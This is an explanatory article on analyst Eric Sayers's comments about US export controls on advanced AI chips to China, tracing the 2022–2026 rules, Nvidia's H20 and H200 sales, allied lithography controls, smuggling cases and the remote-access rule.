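# Eric Sayers on US Export Controls on Advanced Chips to China

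## Who is Eric Sayers, and what do the chip controls restrict?

Eric Sayers is a Washington analyst of defence and security in the Indo-Pacific. He is a managing director at Beacon Global Strategies (BGS), a consultancy that advises companies on public policy and national security, and a nonresident fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Since 2022 he has commented occasionally on US export controls aimed at China. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The controls on China restrict advanced computer chips, of the kind that train AI systems and run supercomputers, and the machines that make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It published the main set on 7 October 2022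 and made large revisions in October 2023 and December 2024.

### From naval strategy to consulting

Sayers' background is in defence. According to Beacon Global Strategies' biography, *Eric Sayers*, he was a research fellow at the Pacific Forum, where he worked on the US-Japan alliance and naval strategy in Asia. From 2011 to 2014 he advised Randy Forbes, a Republican congressman, on defence. He then joined the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain and, according to his Defense One author page, *Eric Sayers*, was its lead adviser on the Indo-Pacific from 2014 to 2016. From 2016 to 2018 he advised Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of US Pacific Command (now US Indo-Pacific Command). The Beacon biography lists no post at BIS or in the chip industry.

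Sayers's main job is at BGS, though news stories may identify him as an AEI fellow. He has been at BGS since January 2018, and the firm announced his promotion to managing director on 6 October 2022 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2022), the day before BIS published the chip rules. BGS advises companies whose business depends on rules like these. In January 2026 it opened a practice devoted to export controls and industrial strategy. Its head, Meghan Harris, had worked for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and for the US chip industry's trade association, and its new senior adviser, Kevin Kurland, had spent nearly three decades at BIS. In the announcement, carried in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026), Sayers said the team would help clients "turn regulatory complexity into strategic advantage".

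None of this is evidence that a client shaped anything he said. The announcement names no clients, so outsiders can't check, and the business interests involved could favor different rules. A chipmaker loses sales under a strict rule, a US cloud company may gain from a rule that holds back a Chinese rival, and a consultancy gains from any rule complicated enough that companies need help understanding it. The consulting work probably matters more for his recommendations than for his descriptions, since anyone can check a claim that a rule breaks with past policy. Knowing who pays his firm would help readers judge a recommendation such as his 2023 call for Washington to support US cloud companies abroad.

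### What he has said, and where

The known record on technology controls is short:

- 15 February 2022, essay. Sayers and Kanapathy (2022), in *U.S. Peppers China With New Restrictions*, surveyed Washington's new limits on trade and investment with China for the magazine Foreign Policy. Ivan Kanapathy was a colleague at BGS, and both men signed with that affiliation. The essay came out almost eight months before the October 2022 controls, so it can't be a comment on them.
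- 3 October 2022, press quotation. Nakashima and Whalen (2022), reporting for the Washington Post on rules that BIS had not yet published, quoted Sayers calling the plan "a form of technology containment".
- 4 October 2022, press quotation. He told the Financial Times (2022) that the package was "bold" and would earn the Biden administration goodwill with China hawks in Congress.
- 8 October 2022, press quotation. Nellis, Freifeld and Alper (2022), in *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*, a Reuters report, quoted him on the scope of the published rules and on how much would depend on their implementation.
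- Undated, panel and commentary. CNAS's *Eric Sayers*, a page at the Center for a New American Security, where he was once an adjunct fellow, lists him as a speaker at an online event on the executive order restricting US investment in Chinese technology. President Biden signed that order in August 2023. The page also lists an article by Sayers on China's "push for tech supremacy" as a challenge for Biden.
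- 13 November 2023, opinion essay. With the retired admiral Mark Montgomery he wrote The Hill's *Don’t let China take over the cloud*, which is mainly about Chinese cloud companies. One sentence welcomes new export controls as "a good first step" and asks for tighter listing of Huawei and Alibaba. The date comes from FDD's *Eric Sayers*, a page at Montgomery's think tank.
- 15 January 2026, corporate statement. This is the remark about clients in the BGS announcement.

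The three quotations from October 2022 are the core of the record and total fewer than ninety words. Sayers gave two of them before the rules were public, when he could only react to what officials had told reporters. He has no known comment on the Chinese companies that BIS blacklisted in December 2022 or on the December 2024 revision. The cloud essay appeared within a month of the October 2023 revision but does not name that rule. The Washington Post and the Financial Times identified him by his BGS affiliation, while Reuters and The Hill mentioned only AEI. Much of his other published work covers defence, including military aid to Taiwan and the posture of US forces in Asia.

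### What the October 2022 controls cover

For decades before 2022, US policy on semiconductors was "primarily market driven and laissez faire", according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed that with its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which introduced several restrictions at once. They are easiest to understand as attempts to close different routes to computing power.

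BIS added entry 3A090 to its list of controlled goods. From 21 October 2022, anyone sending a chip above the entry's performance threshold to China needed a licence. BIS reviews most of these licence applications with a presumption of denial.

A buyer might instead combine many weaker chips, so BIS added a control on chips for supercomputers. A much wider range of chips needs a licence if the seller knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and colleagues reported that the rule defines a supercomputer as any system with more than 100 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) within 6,400 square feet of floor space. Two industry sources told them that this definition could also cover commercial data centres at large Chinese technology companies.

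China needs chipmaking equipment to make the chips itself, so BIS also required a licence for equipment going to Chinese factories that produce chips beyond certain generations. For processors the line is roughly the "14-nanometre" generation (a smaller number means a newer process), with separate lines for the two main kinds of memory chip. The October rules built on letters that the government had sent, without public notice, to the US toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials earlier in 2022. Those letters effectively made the companies stop shipments to Chinese-owned factories producing advanced processors. Foreign companies with factories in China got a reprieve, and South Korea's industry ministry expected no significant disruption for Samsung and SK Hynix.

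Because machines need people to install and repair them, the rules bar "US persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even where no US-made product is involved. BIS already had similar powers, but they applied only to work connected with weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm K&L Gates' summary, *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022).

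The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Without it, US law would not ordinarily cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese company. Under the rule, the seller needs a licence from BIS if the chip was made with US software, designs or machines, meets the performance threshold, and is going to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. The rule has a very wide reach because, as Nakashima and Whalen noted, hardly any chip in the world is made without American tools or design software. Washington had used versions of the rule before, first against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and then against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

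Besides these rules about goods, BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. In December 2022 BIS added the memory chipmaker YMTC to the list. For 21 Chinese companies in the AI chip business, including Cambricon, BIS combined the listing with a foreign direct product rule. Alper (2022) explained in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* that this effectively cut them off from technology made anywhere in the world with US equipment.

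### Why the rules cover the whole country

The stated purpose of the controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), referred to high-end chips "used in military applications". But the licence requirement applies equally to Chinese video companies, universities and weapons laboratories.

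The argument for such broad controls is that civilian and military buyers are hard to separate. The same advanced chip can train a shopping recommender or simulate a warhead. China's government also has a policy of "civil-military fusion", under which civilian companies pass technology to the armed forces. US officials cited this policy both before the October rules and when they added YMTC to the Entity List. Inspections are a weak remedy because US officials need approval from China's commerce ministry to visit a Chinese company and check where a product went. Enforcing a rule based on the buyer's identity therefore requires information that the Chinese government can withhold. Basing the rule only on the chip and its destination avoids this problem, unless someone moves the chip through a third country.

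The controls hurt harmless buyers and the US companies that would have sold to them. For this reason, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) called the controls "too blunt an instrument" for the long term. It also warned that they could erode the US companies' market dominance, which makes the controls effective. CSIS's *Export Controls* said the controls initially affected less than 1 percent of chips sold, but would cover more products every year as technology advanced past the fixed threshold.

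### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100 chip, which AI companies widely used to train large models in 2022, shows how the threshold worked. Under entry 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions.

One condition set a threshold for computing performance. The number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, had to be 4,800 or more. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could change the score by choosing a different format. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both 8 × 624 and 16 × 312 equal 4,992, just over the threshold.

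The other condition was interconnect speed, or how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives the threshold as a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more across all inputs and outputs, excluding links to volatile memory. Nvidia's own link on the A100 runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It left the computing alone and slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second.

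| | 2022 threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score (bits × TOPS) | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes a second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Met both conditions | | Yes | No |

So the A800 needed no licence under the new entry, as long as it was not going to a supercomputer or a blacklisted buyer. Its slower link wasted time when training a large model, because training spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. For a job that fits on one chip, the A800 was as good as the A100.

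### What BIS added in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, so any chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800. BIS also introduced performance density, the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.04. The density rule keeps a company from splitting one large processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and selling them together. The revision also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended the chip licence requirement to some forty other countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through a middleman.

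The revision of 2 December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on. These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists eight major actions in the package, starting with the country-wide restriction on this memory and a longer list of restricted equipment. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, exempting countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that have their own controls.

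Both revisions dealt mainly with the movement of goods. A Chinese company imports nothing when it rents time on chips in a data centre abroad, a practice known as remote access. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers' identities as late as June 2026. BIS issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026.

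## What did Sayers think the October 2022 controls were for?

Sayers thought the Biden administration wanted to hold back China's technology rather than just make competition with China fairer. He came to this view during 2022, and what senior officials said that autumn mostly supports it. By December he was also calling the policy a doctrine, which is a larger claim, and the chip sales of 2025 and 2026 count against it.

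### How his description changed during 2022

In their February essay, Sayers and Kanapathy described a "flurry of new restrictions" on exports, imports, investment and securities as the defensive side of US policy. The offensive side was the money Congress was moving to spend on American technology, manufacturing and defence.

They gave the restrictions more than one motive. In the essay's opening, which Beacon Global Strategies posted on its site, they presented the 2018 tariffs as a response to subsidies, forced technology transfer and state-sponsored theft of intellectual property. Those are complaints about fairness, while the export controls and investment screening that followed addressed security concerns about defence technology and strategic industries. The two men saw little difference between the Trump and Biden administrations on any of this, and they expected the same approach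 to continue in 2022.

In October Sayers used a stronger term, describing the coming rules to the Washington Post as "technology containment". After BIS published them, Nellis and colleagues reported his view that the administration was making a new bid to contain China's advances instead of simply levelling the playing field. That contrast is the reporters' paraphrase, but it is probably fair, since he had used "containment" himself five days earlier. He was more cautious in the part they quoted directly, calling the scope and potential impacts "quite stunning" but adding that "the devil will of course be in the details of implementation".

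In December 2022, Politico reported that Sayers had called the policy a "Biden doctrine" and a departure from a three-decade strategy.

The comparison with the 1990s is reasonable. Nellis and colleagues also wrote that the rules could be the biggest shift in US policy on sending technology to China since then, and CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades. But putting Biden's name on the change fits slightly oddly with the February essay, which dated the turn to 2018 and found the two administrations much alike. The best argument for the label is that the October 2022 controls applied to a whole country, while the measures against Huawei singled out one company.

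### What each aim would require of a rule

*China's Brute Force Economics* (2022), an article in the Texas National Security Review, lists many complaints about how China competes, including closed markets, massive subsidies that let Chinese firms wipe out foreign rivals, compulsory technology transfer and espionage. A policy of levelling the playing field targets those practices. If Beijing subsidises a chip so heavily that it sells below cost, Washington can impose a tariff to offset the subsidy, and China can get the tariff removed by ending the subsidy. If the policy works, American companies should sell more in China.

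During the Cold War, containment meant the United States trying to stop Soviet power from spreading. Applied to technology, it means keeping a capability from a rival, in this case China, however well the rival behaves. A containment rule has to set its limit by what a product can do, and it has to cover foreign suppliers and every buyer who might pass the product on. American companies lose sales even when the rule works, and China could not get it lifted by reforming its trade practices.

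A government that wants to stay ahead also has to decide whether, and how fast, to raise the limit as technology improves. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years, and the limit starts level with the best chip. If the limit rises at the same pace but two years late, China can always import chips half as good as the best. If the limit never moves, the gap keeps growing even though nobody has tightened the rule. China can import chips half as good as the best after two years, a quarter as good after four and an eighth as good after six.

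The October 2022 controls look like containment because BIS set a fixed threshold and because a Chinese company could not have bought an A100 by giving up its subsidies.

Part of the package did depend on conduct. On the same day, Nellis and colleagues reported, BIS put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its "unverified list", for companies that US officials had been unable to inspect. Under a new policy, if a government kept blocking inspections for 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. Beijing could prevent this by letting the inspectors in. But the inspections were meant to check whether a buyer could be trusted with American technology, which has little to do with fair trade.

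The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, asked Washington that day to work with other countries on the rules so as to "help level the playing field". It presumably meant the field between American companies and foreign competitors who could still sell to China. So the phrase can describe a worry about the controls as well as an alternative to them.

### What US officials said they wanted

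Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came closest to making the same point as Sayers. In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out, he described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this no longer suited the times, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

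Sullivan discussed two ways for a country to enlarge its lead: advancing faster and slowing its rival. But he made the remark about the lead while explaining export controls, which can't make American companies advance faster. He also cited the controls on Russia as proof that such measures could wear down an adversary's capabilities over time, so it would be hard to read his remarks as a plan for fairer trade.

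In April 2023 Sullivan used softer wording, calling the chip controls "tailored measures" and rejecting Beijing's description of them as a technology blockade. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple its economy from China's and wanted trade to continue where it didn't threaten security or human rights.

Raimondo's denial doesn't really contradict Sayers. She denied decoupling, which means separating two whole economies. Sayers's phrase was "technology containment", and a country can contain a rival in advanced computing while still buying its consumer goods. The United States and China traded about $690 billion of goods in 2022, a record at the time, which is consistent with both accounts.

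The government's official explanation, that the controls only keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, is a more serious rival to Sayers's reading. The country-wide scope fits both readings, since officials who can't tell military buyers from civilian ones would need it for either aim. But Sullivan's talk of the largest possible lead makes Sayers's reading more likely, because a purely military control would only need to restrict the level of computing that weapons require.

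### From the H20 to the H200

Calling a policy a doctrine implies that the same principle will decide later cases. For the rest of Biden's term it more or less did, since BIS tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024. President Trump's second term has tested the principle harder, starting with the H20 chip.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its computing score is about 2,370, which is about half the main limit of 4,800 and just below a lower limit of 2,400 at which it would have been restricted. But its memory is faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of the same generation. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, which means running a trained model. The processor must reread the model's parameters from memory to produce each new word, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

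*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* recounts that the rules still let Nvidia ship the H20 to China when Trump returned to office. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia it needed a licence, which stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. Stopping the sales was the obvious next step if the policy was to keep the largest possible lead.

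Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia announced on 14 July that it was applying for licences and had been assured it would get them. California Insider's *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then confirmed that the sales were part of a wider trade deal in which Beijing would end its ban on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics whose supply China dominates. This is a bigger break with containment than the H20's performance would suggest, because a government that trades away a control for minerals shows that the control is negotiable, and a rival can then ask what it would take to remove the next one.

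In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200. By BIS's formula this chip scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. Under a rule BIS issued on 13 January 2026, buyers in China still needed a licence, but BIS would judge applications one by one, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming denial. Nvidia also had to bring the chips, which are made in Taiwan, through the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff before sending them on.

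The H200 belongs to the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained barred from sale to China. Selling China the previous generation while withholding the newest looks very much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had said the United States was giving up.

The change also bears out Sayers's remark about implementation. The licence requirement stayed in place, but a different standard for granting licences was enough to open the market. How staff handled applications also mattered. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

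### The argument over selling

The White House's case for the H200 sales was about market share. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, backed them as a way to bring American competition into the home market of Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Every chip Nvidia sells to a Chinese internet company is a sale Huawei doesn't make, and Huawei needs sales to pay for its next design.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put the point more strongly in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that restrictions speed up China's rise because they force Chinese buyers who would prefer American chips to turn to domestic ones. In September 2025, soon after Washington had cleared the H20, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia products. ITIF thought this showed that the American ban had been giving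 China what it wanted.

The same episode can also be read as evidence that China's drive for its own chips doesn't depend on an American ban, and that lifting the ban won't end it, since Beijing shuts out American chips even when Washington is willing to sell them. ITIF could answer that the earlier restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed to become good enough for Beijing to risk shutting out American chips. Both accounts fit the facts so far. They differ on what China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe.

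On 28 July 2025, twenty security experts and former officials wrote to Lutnick opposing sales of the H20 to China. According to *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales*, they called the reversal on H20 sales a "strategic misstep" and argued that the chip wasn't outdated because it was strong at inference. They also feared that the decision would encourage China to ask for more, and that some of the other 24 countries needing licences for such chips might do the same. Trump approved a much stronger chip within five months, although that doesn't show that the H20 decision led to it.

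A third argument for selling, made by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others, is that it keeps China reliant on American computing power, which gives Washington something to withhold later. This works only if Chinese companies are willing to buy the chips. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

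### Where the sales stand in late 2026

Sacks was right for about eight months. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that in July 2026 the United States was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips arrived in August, when Beijing began giving companies such as ByteDance and Tencent import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

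Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company after Huang resigned, said it had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason. By then Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. For most of 2026, then, China's limits on H200 imports were tighter than the US limits on exporting them there.

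US policy is now mixed. BIS has tightened the rules on remote access but left the H200 licences available. Congress is less divided. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give both chambers 30 days to review such exports and possibly block them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. Senators of both parties were hostile when Huang, by then back in charge of Nvidia, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

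Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms under different US policies. Rhodium estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington revoked the H200 licences and also enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access. It estimates that the advantage would shrink to between three and five times by 2030 if Washington took a more transactional approach and let Chinese firms rent chips from large US cloud companies. The first estimate combines three measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the H200 sales. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

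A muddled policy would be hard to call a doctrine, but much of what Sayers described in 2022 remains in force. Nvidia's newest chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment are still off limits to China, and American law still treats the whole country as a risk. Washington has dropped the principle of keeping the largest possible lead, at least for the H200. Sayers has made no known public comment on the H20 or the H200, so it is unclear whether he would still call the policy a doctrine.

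## Could the controls work without allies and strict enforcement?

Sayers has made no known public statement about the Dutch or Japanese controls, chip smuggling or how well BIS enforces its rules. But his caveat that much would depend on implementation has held up well since October 2022. The United States can't keep China from making advanced chips without help from the Netherlands and Japan, because no American company makes the lithography machines that chip factories need. It depends less on allies to restrict finished chips, but smugglers have still got chips probably worth billions of dollars into China.

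### Backfilling and the case of ASML

Backfilling occurs when a foreign supplier sells a product that Washington has barred US firms from selling. If BIS stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, and Tokyo Electron sells the factory a similar one, Lam loses the order with little effect on the factory.

BIS at first limited this risk by choosing its targets. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the October 2022 controls named 11 types of advanced equipment for which US technology had no foreign substitute. Washington acted before its allies partly because Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment, and partly to prove that it would accept costs before asking others to. CSIS still thought long-term success depended on the Netherlands and Japan.

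The most important foreign supplier is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML has no American rival, so its sales to China aren't strictly backfilling, but they have much the same effect because they equip an industry that Washington is trying to hold back. China was ASML's third-largest market in 2022 and its second-largest in 2023, the first full year of the US controls, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 China accounted for 27 percent of ASML's revenue and the United States for about 16 percent, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Dutch law allowed ASML to sell many of its older models, so these sales don't show that it broke any rule.

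In June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other countries were undermining US controls by backfilling. He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan didn't cooperate, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

### What the 2023 agreement left open

In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports, according to an unnamed source in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). In March, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced "additional national export control measures" in a letter to parliament. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the letter followed Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech almost word for word. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September.

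The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, from China since 2018, according to Mayer Brown (2023). The new rules covered the previous generation, called immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. A factory can use one to make ordinary 28-nanometre chips. It can also use the same machine to make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer in several slightly offset passes, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has done, though this costs more and produces more defects.

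A licence that depends on what the buyer plans to make is hard to enforce. The Netherlands still lets certain Chinese companies buy one immersion lithography model, the 1980i, to make older chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that Chinese companies then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines.

The Netherlands has tightened its rules since 2023, but by less than it might seem. In September 2024 it extended its own licensing to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. ASML said this would not affect its business because it would apply to the Dutch government for licences it had previously sought from Washington. Domino Theory pointed out that ASML had a motive to play down the effect. It expected the Dutch rules to hurt Chinese chipmaking because Dutch officials could close gaps in enforcement, particularly over servicing. The Dutch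 government tightened its equipment rules again in early 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported.

Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a ban on servicing by ASML's engineers would make it harder for Chinese factories to keep running even the machines ASML sold them years ago. In 2024, Washington pressed the Dutch to stop this servicing. Parts are another gap in the controls, since Chinese toolmakers can put imported components into their own machines.

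### The MATCH Act

In *The Lithography Loophole*, AEI analysts Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) proposed three ways to close the lithography gap: controls based on what a machine can produce instead of what its buyer declares, a presumption of denial for lithography exports to all of China, and limits on servicing the immersion machines already there. Sayers is also at AEI, but he did not write the report and is not known to have endorsed it.

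The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would put much of this into law. It would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and further restrict servicing there, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. If allies did not match the US controls within 150 days, their companies would face penalties and limits on market access, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. In early December 2026, the bill's supporters, led by the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before Congress broke for the holidays.

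Allied governments object mainly to being compelled. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is Chinese state media and has an interest in a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch government had already raised its concerns in Washington in June. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls by discussion.

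ASML argues that a forced cut-off would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of the company's sales were at risk, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. China now accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, so the bank seems to expect ASML to lose roughly half its Chinese business.

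ASML's argument resembles ITIF's case for selling Nvidia chips to China, but it is weaker when applied to machines. A lithography machine keeps producing chips for many years, so China gains much more from importing one than from importing a chip.

The practical objections are stronger. CSIS notes that new lithography controls would require demanding legislative work in both the Netherlands and Japan, and 150 days leaves little time for it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* adds that existing international export control arrangements are too slow and inflexible for rules like these, so each ally has to act under its own law.

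US pressure on allies can also do unintended harm. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule, since delayed, that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. According to CSIS, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly because of US pressure over this rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

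### How restricted chips reach Chinese companies

Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, so a chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it. A Chinese buyer can have a front company in another country order the servers and ship them to China with false labels or paperwork. It can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and run them outside China, or rent time on chips that another company owns. Moving chips into China without a licence is smuggling, but buying through a subsidiary or renting may have been legal, depending on the rules at the time.

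Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI, a research group, recounts that in late 2023 CNAS analysts thought the volume was fairly low but expected it to grow, and that newspapers found widespread smuggling in 2024. Because there is little evidence, CNAS's June 2025 estimate covers a wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

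The best-documented prosecution is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), prosecutors said the network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The hardware site 3dtested reported that a Houston business owner had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors alleged that two other men, in New York and Ontario, had worked with employees of a Hong Kong shipping company and a Chinese AI company, and that the smugglers had relabelled the boxes with an invented brand name, "Sandkyan".

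Other cases rest on allegations. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men accused of sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, those servers would hold roughly 67,000 chips, almost half of CNAS's middle estimate for all of 2024. If prosecutors prove the charge, the middle of CNAS's range will look much more plausible than the bottom.

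The cases also complicate David Sacks's claim that China was rejecting American chips, since smugglers wouldn't take such risks unless buyers in China were willing to pay.

BIS has had few people and little money to stop smuggling. Its budget for fiscal 2024 was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. CNAS found that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes several of the main smuggling routes.

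### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

On 31 May 2026 BIS said that companies needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any business whose parent company was headquartered in China, even if that business was outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries without licences, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

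The confusion probably goes back to May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published in its last days. Parts of that rule had restated earlier BIS guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later rule, says the announcement left companies unsure which parts still applied.

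If the officials are right that the subsidiaries needed licences all along, BIS failed to enforce its own rule; if not, it left a gap in the rules for about a year. The think tank FDD (2026) said there was "clear evidence" that companies in China's military industrial base had gained far more computing power than they could have bought at home. It called for a congressional investigation and for BIS to begin cutting off Chinese companies' access to unlawfully obtained chips.

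### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule took effect on 19 November, though it is sometimes described as a proposal, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

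Morrison Foerster explains that a "large amount" means a total computing score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The total covers data centres that operate as one network, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

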